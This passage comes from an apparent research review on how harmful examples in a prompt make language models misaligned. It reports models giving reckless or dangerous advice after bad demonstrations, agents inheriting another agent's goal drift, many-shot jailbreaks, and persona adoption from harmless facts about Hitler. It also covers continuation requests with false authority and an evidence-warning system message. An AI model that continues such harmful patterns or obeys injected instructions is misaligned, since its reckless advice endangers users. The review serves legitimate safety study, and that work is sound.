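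They favour the conflict hypothesis, partly because of what models wrote in their reasoning before giving misaligned answers. The models mentioned harm, danger or recklessness in 67% of a sample of 264 reasoning traces. Before telling the scuba diver that nothing bad would happen, Gemini 3 Pro described a conflict between completing the pattern of incorrect responses and giving safe advice, and noted that a safety warning would break the pattern. In another run on the same question, it decided to put safety first and listed burst lungs, gas embolism and drowning as risks.

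These traces are good evidence that models often recognize what they are doing, but weaker evidence that a conflict causes the bad answers. Several questions are about dangerous situations, so traces that led to safe answers would probably mention danger too. The paper doesn't report how many do. A trace would also count if it described the examples as reckless without assessing the model's own answer.

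The hypothesis does make a prediction: telling the model which aim comes first should change the result. Afonin and colleagues added "Prioritize Safety" or "Prioritize adhering to context" to the start of prompts with false examples. These are the misalignment rates in percent:

| Model | No instruction | Prioritise safety | Prioritise context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
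| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

Three models behaved as predicted, but Grok 4 did not become more misaligned when told to prioritise context, and the safety instruction only roughly halved its rate of misalignment. Grok 4 may already have been following the context as closely as it ever would, but we can't determine this from the experiment.

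A two-word instruction that takes Gemini 3 Pro from 24.2% to 1.2% is useful in practice, but the experiment is not a very demanding test of the hypothesis. Whatever made the model misbehave, if it follows instructions it should become safer when told to be safe and follow bad examples more closely when told to follow the context. A more informative test would be to ask the model, with the examples still in its prompt, how harmful its own answer is. Its ratings should shift if the examples had changed its idea of harm, but stay about the same if it had given in to a conflict.

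### How reliable the rates are

GPT-4o probably missed some of the misalignment. Two of the researchers checked 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro by hand. One judged 26 misaligned and the other 27, while GPT-4o flagged only 17. The researchers agreed with each other 98% of the time and with GPT-4o 91% to 93% of the time. If the same held for the other models, the true rates would be about one and a half times those in the table. Claude Opus 4.8, the judge Liu and colleagues used, also missed some cases. After finance examples, human raters found 31.3% of a sample misaligned and the judge found 27.5%.

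Comparisons between studies are less reliable. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers from a fine-tuned model, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which model acted as judge and whether scores exactly on a threshold counted. They also criticise the widely used judge prompt, which Afonin and colleagues adopted, for telling the judge "I am worried it might be harmful for humans". GPT-4o was too lenient in the hand-checked sample, even though this wording might be expected to inflate the rates.

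Gupta and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art, with nothing harmful in the data, made 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of a few percent may therefore result more from the data being unusual than from it being harmful. Afonin and colleagues can't rule this out for the models with the lowest rates, because their control prompts contained no examples. This is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's much higher rates, especially since its rate dropped to about 1% when most of the examples were true.

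A single overall rate also combines very different failures. Domingues and colleagues tested fine-tuned models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The answers in Afonin and colleagues' study include both careless advice and hostility to human control. After 1,024 finance examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed merging all human consciousness into a single network and called this "the ultimate high-risk, high-reward investment in our species' future", an answer that is misaligned by any standard but still framed as an investment.

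The main limit on these conclusions is the format of the prompt. All the examples were in one user message, which ended with a blank for the model to fill in. When Liu and colleagues put similar bad advice in separate assistant messages, as in a real conversation, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time unless the final message also asked them to continue in the same way. Presenting the same text as documents to consult also had almost no effect. A few bad answers earlier in a chat are therefore much less likely to cause broad misalignment than the headline figure of 24% suggests.

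### From a narrow lesson to a general one

The conflict hypothesis explains why a model might follow the examples in its context, but not why examples about money should affect its answer to a question about a hangover. Sixteen pieces of reckless financial advice fit the rule "be reckless about money" just as well as "be reckless". A model that adopted the narrow rule would face no conflict when someone asked about anything else, so something must make the model more likely to adopt the general rule.

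Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied this choice in fine-tuning. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field only, but that it needs an extra penalty to do so. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities Q has moved from another set P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

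If a model gave a safe answer 99% probability before training and 80% afterwards, with a harmful answer making up the rest, the divergence would be 0.18 nats. Penalising changes like this on other subjects would discourage the model from becoming reckless about everything.

Without the penalty, models learned the general solution. It fitted the training data better, held up better under random changes to the weights, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that in its original training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an easier way to get the narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No schedule produced a model that learned the bad financial advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

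Restricting which parts of the model can change works better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers on the training topic (p_in) and on another topic (p_out). Across five models and many training settings, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope β shows how strongly the behaviour carries over. For medical advice carrying over to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that was unsafe on 90% of medical questions would be unsafe on 42% of the do-it-yourself questions in the first case and 30% in the second. The general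 solution is therefore a strong tendency but not inevitable. Sycophancy was harder to contain. It carried over to new topics almost completely, whichever layers the training changed.

Afonin and colleagues see their results as the same kind of unwanted generalisation, and suggest that larger models may be more susceptible because they generalise better. The comparison is limited because examples in a prompt don't change any weights, so how well a solution survives weight changes can't matter there. The closest equivalent is the odds, before the model sees the examples, between two rules that fit them equally well. Those odds may favour general recklessness over recklessness about money alone if general recklessness has more influence on how a model predicts ordinary text.

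To check this, researchers would need to know how often models give bad advice on the examples' own topic, but Afonin and colleagues excluded questions on that topic. A model that stays well behaved on other topics may have adopted the narrow rule, or it may not have followed the examples at all. The open Qwen and Mistral models that Liu and colleagues tested with up to 128 examples showed little sign of a narrow rule. Most refused or became incoherent.

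## Behaviour to continue or text to consult

Afonin and colleagues' prompts are formatted so that the model is likely to continue the bad examples. But assistants also read bad text that nobody wants them to continue, such as web pages, complaints and old logs. If reading it were enough to cause broad misalignment, letting a model search the web would be a serious problem.

Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping a set of harmful answers fixed and changing how the prompt presented them. They use "continuation framing" to mean presenting text as behaviour for the model to continue rather than as information for it to consult.

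### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro and harmful advice about finance or extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each of eight harmful answers followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question and an open slot for the response. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word and in the same order, as excerpts to consult, without the original questions. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, and asked the model 64 questions after each set. These are the misalignment rates in percent, with the gaps in percentage points:

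| Harmful advice about | Demonstrations | Documents | Average gap | Range across the ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 | 11 to 41 |
| Sports | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 20 to 44 |

If the format made no difference, each set would be equally likely to favour the documents or the demonstrations, and the chance of all ten favouring the same format would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The documents also led to more incoherent answers, which were counted as not misaligned, but the gaps were slightly larger without that rule (34.4 and 33.4 points).

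The result held in four other layouts, including XML and a plain transcript, with 35 new questions. The gap was at least 51 points in each, probably because the new questions came from a set designed to bring out bad traits. The documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject, and 11.4% in the eighth, which was sports advice in a plain transcript.

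So for Gemini, exposure to bad text in a prompt was not enough. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports, however, that training on text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned.

### What makes text look like behaviour to continue

The two versions differ in several ways at once, so Liu and colleagues took one set of eight finance answers and presented it in eight formats:

| Format | Misalignment rate (%) |
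|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a header | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect under either label. The "negative examples" label is almost an instruction not to copy the answers, so the other label, which doesn't describe them as bad, is the better test. Asking the model to continue the style, however, made even the documents more harmful than the original demonstrations.

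The demonstrations contained no such request, so something in their format must have served as one, most likely the open slot at the end. Adding only that slot to the documents would test this.

The request did not cause broad misalignment when matched safe advice replaced the harmful content, in either finance or sports. Broad misalignment in Gemini therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

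Liu and colleagues acknowledge that plain instruction-following predicts the same thing. A model that follows instructions will answer recklessly when asked to continue in a reckless style and safely when asked to continue in a safe one. In one of their experiments, describing a misaligned persona without any examples led to misaligned answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for finance demonstrations. The model may likewise have taken the harmful documents mainly as a sign of the attitude the user wanted. This explanation is less natural for the main experiment, where the user asked only for an answer. It would work there only if the model treats the layout itself as an instruction.

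### Assistant history and tool history

In a real conversation, message roles also tell the model where text came from. Liu and colleagues built histories in which the harmful answers were either the assistant's own earlier replies or the output of a tool it had called. The last user message either just asked a new question or also asked the model to continue the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier responses. These are the misalignment rates in percent, from 105 answers each:

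| Model and subject | Assistant history | With request to continue | Tool history | With request to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

To measure how much the role matters, they compared the effect of the request in the two kinds of history:

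Γ = (assistant with request − assistant without) − (tool with request − tool without)

Gemini followed the assistant and tool histories about equally, with Γ at about 3 points for finance and 0 for sports. For Grok, Γ was about 34 points for finance and 17 for sports. Asked how society should treat criminals, Grok called for executing all of them after an assistant history, but after the matching tool history it declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation.

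The difference in Grok is large, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Gemini's measured rates of misalignment are probably too low. In a small sample that deliberately included difficult cases, a human rater classed as misaligned all 11 answers that Gemini gave after a request to continue, while the judge model had flagged only two.

Models can trust tools more than users, so Grok's resistance doesn't show a general distrust of tools. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems and attributed them either to a tool or to the user. All nine accepted the wrong answers more often when they were attributed to a tool. A model could reasonably defer to a tool on arithmetic but not on attitudes towards criminals. The models were responding to an unverified claim about the source, and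 they also believed users more when the users described carrying out a calculation.

### Histories that models continue without a request

Bad assistant histories had little effect on either model without a request to continue. This seems to conflict with the running-total task, where models made more mistakes after earlier mistakes although nobody had asked them to. *AMEL* (2026) found that models judging one item after another also drifted towards their own earlier verdicts, and that five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model was initially unsure.

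This is probably because the next turn in those cases continued the same task, so the conversation implied that the model should carry on. Liu and colleagues changed the subject after the bad advice. They did not test whether a history of bad financial answers makes the next financial answer worse without a request, which would be more common in a real chat.

Agents that take over unfinished work are in a similar position. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned the profit goal, but the newer models kept to it for 30 steps. The researchers had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued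 the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the task.

They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A model that inherits a fund invested entirely in the wrong stocks therefore starts with a score of 1, whatever it intends to do. In one version, most of the models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Failing to undo the earlier agent's work is a milder fault than adopting its goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put a queue of patients in order, nearly all the models recovered from the inherited behaviour.

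How well a model generally followed its system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would inherit drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message, but it was among the models most affected by GPT-4o-mini's history.

### Retrieved documents

Many products search a collection of documents and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question about finance or sports. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, and to 18.8% and 54.5% when it presented the same documents as behaviour to follow.

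The results on unrelated questions were less clear. With continuation framing, 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned after finance documents, which was not a significant increase. After sports documents, the figure was 50%, but it came from only 22 answers.

Documents are less harmless when the user is asking for something dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put harmful questions to five open models, with different sets of Wikipedia articles in the prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer, in percent:

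| Model | No documents | Random safe documents | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Documents with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Correct answers are not always harmful, but separate safety judges also found every model least safe when the documents contained the answer. The models were safer with random documents than with none, so a longer prompt can't be the cause. On-topic documents without the answer clearly increased unsafe responses only in Qwen. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), an earlier comparison of eleven models, also found that a safe model with safe documents can give unsafe answers.

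These findings are compatible with Gemini's near-zero rates. In Liu and colleagues' tests, users asked innocent questions, so the documents could do harm only by changing the model's attitude. In the Wikipedia tests, the documents supplied facts to a user with bad intentions. Presenting text as evidence may stop a model from adopting the text's attitude without stopping it from passing on the contents.

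### Marking text as evidence

Liu and colleagues also tested a system message that told Gemini to treat a block of text as untrusted evidence. The user message contained harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, which in some cases falsely claimed special authority. It was identical with and without the system message. These are the misalignment rates in percent:

| Instruction in the user message | Finance, no system message | Sports, no system message | Either, with system message |
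|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to continue | 53.3 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Request with false authority | 40.0 | 56.2 | 0.0 |

Each zero means 0 of 105 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. The model could still use the text it had been warned about. In a separate check, it had to find a code that appeared only inside the untrusted block, and it succeeded in all 64 cases under each version of the warning.

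The system message both described the text as evidence and gave that description a higher priority than the user's instruction. Putting the same sentence in the user message would help separate the effect of the description from the effect of its priority. Liu and colleagues don't present the system message as a general defence, since they tested only fixed attacks on one model.

The position of the warning may also matter. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models gave special weight to the text nearest the start of the prompt, not to the system message as such. Extra sentences placed before the key instruction weakened its effect. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared a real system message with the same text placed in a user message under a label. When instructions conflicted in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed an operator's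 instruction at the start of the prompt less often if it was a real system message. This may be because the list of available tools sat beside the real system message. But OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed a real developer message sent last in about 88% of conflicts, compared with 54% to 63% for the labelled text. A developer who relies on an evidence warning should therefore test it on the model that will run the product.

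### Whether models represent the difference

For such a warning to work, a model must distinguish text it should follow from text it should consult, and use that distinction when it answers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied both steps in open Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The researchers kept a passage's wording fixed and changed whether the prompt used it as a rule, as evidence or as a distraction. A linear classifier could identify the passage's function from the model's internal activity, even when the surrounding prompt had new wording.

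The answers didn't reliably respect that function, however. Chen and colleagues broke the passage's influence on the next token into many small contributions, each roughly

|g| × |ΔB| × cos θ

Here ΔB is the change in what the model's attention carries over from the passage when the passage's content changes, g is the sensitivity of the token's log-probability to that change, and θ is the angle between the two. A contribution can be too small to matter, or point in the wrong direction and cancel another. A model can therefore represent a passage as evidence and still write something that contradicts it.

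Liu and colleagues looked for a similar signal in gpt-oss-20B. They found a pattern of activity that was strongest when harmful text came with a request to continue it, but changing this activity didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. We still don't know what inside a model makes demonstrations and documents affect it differently.

### How many models show the gap

Only some models showed the gap. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after finance demonstrations and 12.5% of the time after false but harmless ones, but never after the matching documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a gap only for false statements (6.2% against 0%). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap because they gave no misaligned answers in either format.

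Those three models gave only 32 answers in each condition. If a model's true rate were 6.2%, like Kimi's, the chance of seeing no misaligned answers would be 0.938³², or about 13%. A rate like Gemini's would almost certainly have produced at least one. The zeros therefore rule out a large effect in these models but not a small one.

No direct replication seems to have appeared between August and early December 2026. The evidence for the size of the gap therefore comes from one research group and mostly from one Gemini model, although the ten sets of examples and the human ratings make a fluke unlikely.

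### Example libraries and replayed transcripts

Some developers keep a library of past conversations and insert the most relevant ones as demonstrations. Liu and colleagues point out that such examples can imply a policy for the model when they end in an open slot. Presenting the conversations as records to consult is less risky, but it may also remove behaviour the developer wanted the model to copy. If the shop called its five replies evidence, the model might stop copying both the concessions and the friendly tone. The hidden-code check tested only whether the model could still use facts. For now, choosing better examples seems safer for the shop than relying on a label.

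Software that resumes an agent's work often pastes the earlier steps into the prompt as plain text, without marking which came from the model and which from a tool. For a model like Grok, this would remove the information that kept it from following a bad tool history. Keeping the original role labels takes little effort, although it would not have helped Gemini.

A model may also notice that it didn't write the replies attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, replayed transcripts of misaligned behaviour and then asked models whether the assistant's messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 said it hadn't written 88% of them. We can't tell how much of this was recognition, because the researchers had no misaligned transcripts that Claude had written itself, and it might have disowned those too. In ordinary conversations, models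 that were only asked to continue almost never mentioned that someone had replaced a turn.

Models may still react when an earlier reply is replaced with one they did not write. In one test, Wang and colleagues invented an earlier reply that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, for example between independent and big-budget games. In 28% of cases, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as one it had not written. The harmful assistant histories in Liu and colleagues' study were also invented, so the low rates without a request might understate the influence of bad answers that a model wrote itself. A LessWrong post, *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, similarly argues that models continue a role more readily if they think they wrote the earlier turns.

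Deleting the assistant's replies from every conversation history would be a crude remedy. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replacing all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations with "Acknowledged" raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing a single well-chosen reply improved the result in 64%, but most replacements changed nothing. Nobody can yet reliably identify the harmful reply in advance.

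## Examples as evidence about who is speaking

Eight reckless answers changed Gemini's behaviour when they looked like the answerer's own work, but barely changed it when they looked like someone else's documents. One explanation is that a model treats examples as evidence about who is speaking. It would infer a hidden source that could have produced the text so far, such as a careless adviser, and answer the next question as that source would. The shop's five replies might suggest an assistant who is eager to please, and such an assistant would probably also praise a bad poem.

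### Hidden concepts and hidden authors

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized the idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They started from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has inferred the kind of text, which they call a concept, can predict the next word better. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred the shared concept will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

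An ideal learner would average over all the concepts it knows, weighting each by its probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the weight concentrates on the right concept. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the concepts are hidden Markov models (processes that move at random between unseen states and emit a token at each step). After n examples, the ratio of a rival concept's weight to the right concept's weight has been multiplied by e^(nr), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example of the rival to the right concept. If r is negative, the ratio of the weights approaches zero as n grows.

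The examples also have to distinguish between the concepts. The jump from "German" at the end of one example to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next would not occur in a real biography. Such jumps add noise, and the proof requires the difference between the concepts to exceed that noise. Two concepts that predict the examples equally well fail this condition, however many examples there are.

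These concepts needn't be people. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models infer things about a text's author, including the author's beliefs and goals. He imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has one unnamed author. Some authors believe the statements in set A, others believe those in set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

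The articles the network wrote contradicted each other, but 64% of them contained statements from only one set. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity 98% of the time. No reader could do better if each token is one statement and the sets are equally large and don't overlap, because one time in 16 an author who believes everything will open with five statements from the same set and look like an author who believes only that set. When Andreas set the activity to its average for set-A authors, the network wrote set-A statements 89% of the time.

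His evidence from real models is harder to interpret. On TruthfulQA, a prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while one with conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. But the truthful prompt also said the answers came from a careful "Professor Smith", so the increase can't be attributed to the examples alone.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role. Unlike an actor who has studied one part, it keeps a range of characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot never picks an object. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Their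 proposal describes behaviour and takes no position on whether the characters exist as representations inside the model.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic apply the idea to today's assistants. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each fine-tuning answer makes the characters who would have given it more likely. On this account, fine-tuning leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the prompt can narrow further. Many-shot jailbreaks would then work because hundreds of compliant answers in the prompt are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

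This account fits several earlier results. The fourteen polite conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote also made models less toxic, as we'd expect if the models had inferred a considerate speaker. Logical falsehoods misaligned Gemini 3 Pro much less than conspiracy theories did, perhaps because hardly anyone denies, for example, that positive numbers are positive.

### The careless adviser

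The arithmetic is short. Suppose the odds that the speaker is a careless adviser are 1 to 10,000 before any examples, and that a piece of reckless advice is eight times likelier to come from a careless adviser than from an ordinary one. Each reckless example then multiplies the odds by eight:

| Reckless examples | Odds of a careless adviser | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
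| 2 | 64 to 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 512 to 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 4,096 to 10,000 | 29% |
| 5 | 32,768 to 10,000 | 77% |
| 6 | 262,144 to 10,000 | 96% |

Each example supplies the same amount of evidence, but nearly all of the visible change in the model's behavior comes between the third and sixth examples. Someone who tested the model with only two would conclude that the examples were harmless.

Sound answers are also evidence about the speaker, and they are stronger evidence the less often a careless adviser gives them. In a prompt with twelve reckless answers and four sound ones, suppose careless advisers are reckless 80% of the time and ordinary ones 10%. Each sound answer then divides the odds that the speaker is careless by only 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and the speaker is still almost certainly careless. If the figures are 99% and about 12%, a reckless answer is as strong evidence as before, but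 a sound one divides the odds by 88, and the probability that the speaker is careless drops to about 10%. Gemini 3 Pro's misalignment rate fell by two-thirds when a quarter of the false answers in its prompt became true. If the model was inferring a speaker, this drop fits someone who is almost never right better than someone who is merely unreliable.

### Careless about money or about everything

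Now suppose all the examples are about money, and add a third possible speaker, who is careless about money but sensible otherwise. Let the starting odds be 10,000 for the ordinary adviser, 3 for the one who is careless only about money, and 1 for the one who is careless about everything. With the 80% and 10% figures, the probabilities are:

| In the prompt | Ordinary | Careless only about money | Careless about everything |
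|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 6 reckless answers about money | 0.9% | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| 60 reckless answers about money | 0.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 about money, 1 reckless medical answer | 0.3% | 27.2% | 72.5% |
| 6 about money, 1 sound medical answer | 1.2% | 92.0% | 6.8% |

The money examples are equally likely to come from either careless speaker, so the odds between the two stay at 3 to 1 whether there are six examples or sixty. If the starting odds had been 1 to 3, the same six examples would have made general carelessness the most likely explanation, at 74.3%. Only the prior can decide between the two until there is an example on another subject, and a single such example shifts the odds a great deal.

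This suggests that a developer may contain a bad habit better by adding one sound answer on a different subject than by adding several more examples on the same subject. But this prediction is for an ideal learner, and real models sometimes ignore counterexamples, as GPT-3 did with the punctuation rule.

On this account, financial examples can make a model reckless about hangovers only if general recklessness starts with a substantial share of the odds.

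### Belief dynamics

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the arithmetic on real models by changing the evidence and the prior separately. To change the evidence, they varied the number of examples. To change the prior, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity as it runs. They obtained the vector by averaging the activity over prompts that match a trait and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Their formula is

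ln(odds of the persona) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples or steering, N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much each one counts. The exponent α discounts later examples, m is the strength of the steering, and a is its effect per unit. With no steering, no discount, b = −9.2 and γ = 2.1, the formula reproduces the table for the careless adviser.

Steering and examples add up in the formula, so one can stand in for the other. The persona becomes likelier than not at

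N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

examples. For the careless adviser with no discount, that is between four and five. If α is 0.5, it is about 20, and steering that adds 4 to the log-odds brings it down to about 6.

Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples in which the assistant answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The answers fitted one of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes life has no meaning. The persona would reject half of the statements, so the model couldn't match it by always answering yes. The share of the model's answers that matched the persona rose along an S-curve with more examples. When the researchers steered the model towards the persona, it needed fewer examples to reach the same share, and it needed more when they steered it away. When they left some steering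 strengths out of the fit, their predictions for those strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the crossover point N*, the correlation was 0.97.

The formula fits very well, but this doesn't establish that the model computes a posterior (the updated probability of each persona). The formula has four adjustable numbers, and the omitted steering strengths belonged to the same family of curves. In addition, an ideal learner would give each independent example full weight, whereas Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier studies had found that the effect of examples grows more slowly than full weight would imply.

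The S-curve has a simpler explanation. A language model converts its raw token scores into probabilities, and when there are two possible answers, the function it uses is exactly this S-curve. If each example adds a little to the score of the matching answer, and steering adds a little more, the results will follow the formula whether or not the model represents a persona. The formula also worked for a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

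Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula describes average behaviour and allows for only two options, the persona and everything else. It therefore can't represent the choice that matters most for unintended transmission, between an adviser who is careless about money and one who is careless about everything.

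### Harmless facts about Hitler

In the experiments so far, the examples displayed the trait that the researchers then measured. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used examples that did not display it. They put questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life in the prompt without naming him. Each answer gave a fact that was harmless by itself, such as his birth in Austria near the German border or his favourite kind of music. They then asked the model for its name and family details, and separately asked five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

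Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after roughly six facts, and nearly always after fifteen. Its average alignment score on the open questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, although none of the facts contained a political or moral opinion. Elsewhere the researchers report a score of only 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

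The open questions tend to elicit a persona. On a wider set of 38 questions, including some about everyday life and science, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. That is still a large change for a prompt with nothing objectionable in it, and a filter that checks examples one at a time would let them all through.

A speaker explains this result better than a list of separate habits. Suppose the examples show ten unrelated traits, and each has a prior of one in ten as an isolated quirk. Together they have a prior of one in ten billion. A single character with all ten traits has just one prior, and even if it is one in a million, that character is 10,000 times more likely than ten separate quirks. Berczi and colleagues make the same point when they argue that broad concepts have an advantage because they explain more varied evidence.

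This may also explain why up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts must point to a coherent character that the model learned well in training. But fine-tuning on archaic bird names can make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century, so at least some models have learned a suitable one. Perhaps it matters more that the bird names all concern one subject. The rule "use these names for birds" covers every example, just as "be careless about money" covers every financial one. No such rule covers a man's birthplace, habits and taste in music.

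The explanation would be more convincing if someone had offered it before seeing which datasets failed. Reckless financial advice also concerns a single subject, yet it changed Gemini's behaviour on other subjects. Without a separate measurement of the prior, saying that general recklessness had a higher prior than living in the nineteenth century only restates the result.

### One prompt, two speakers

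Berczi and colleagues also mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no birthplace, and put marker tags around only the Hitler facts. The model took on the Hitler identity nearly every time the final question had the tags, and stayed closer to a normal assistant when the question had none. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern.

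No single speaker fits such a prompt. The researchers conclude that the model holds separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text. They may be right, but the model would behave the same way if it had no beliefs about speakers and only followed a rule such as "answer like the examples with the same formatting".

They tried the reverse as well, by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the facts and then putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. They propose that the influences add up:

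log-odds of the persona = prior + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt

The assistant answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five, as we'd expect if more fine-tuning made the loss harder for the prompt to reverse.

Another version of GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to adopt the persona only when the tags were present. Tagged assistant answers reduced the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, but untagged ones raised it to 72%. If its beliefs with and without the tags had been entirely separate, the untagged answers would have left the rate at 60%. The rise could be chance if each percentage comes from 100 answers, as in the main test.

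### Playing a part

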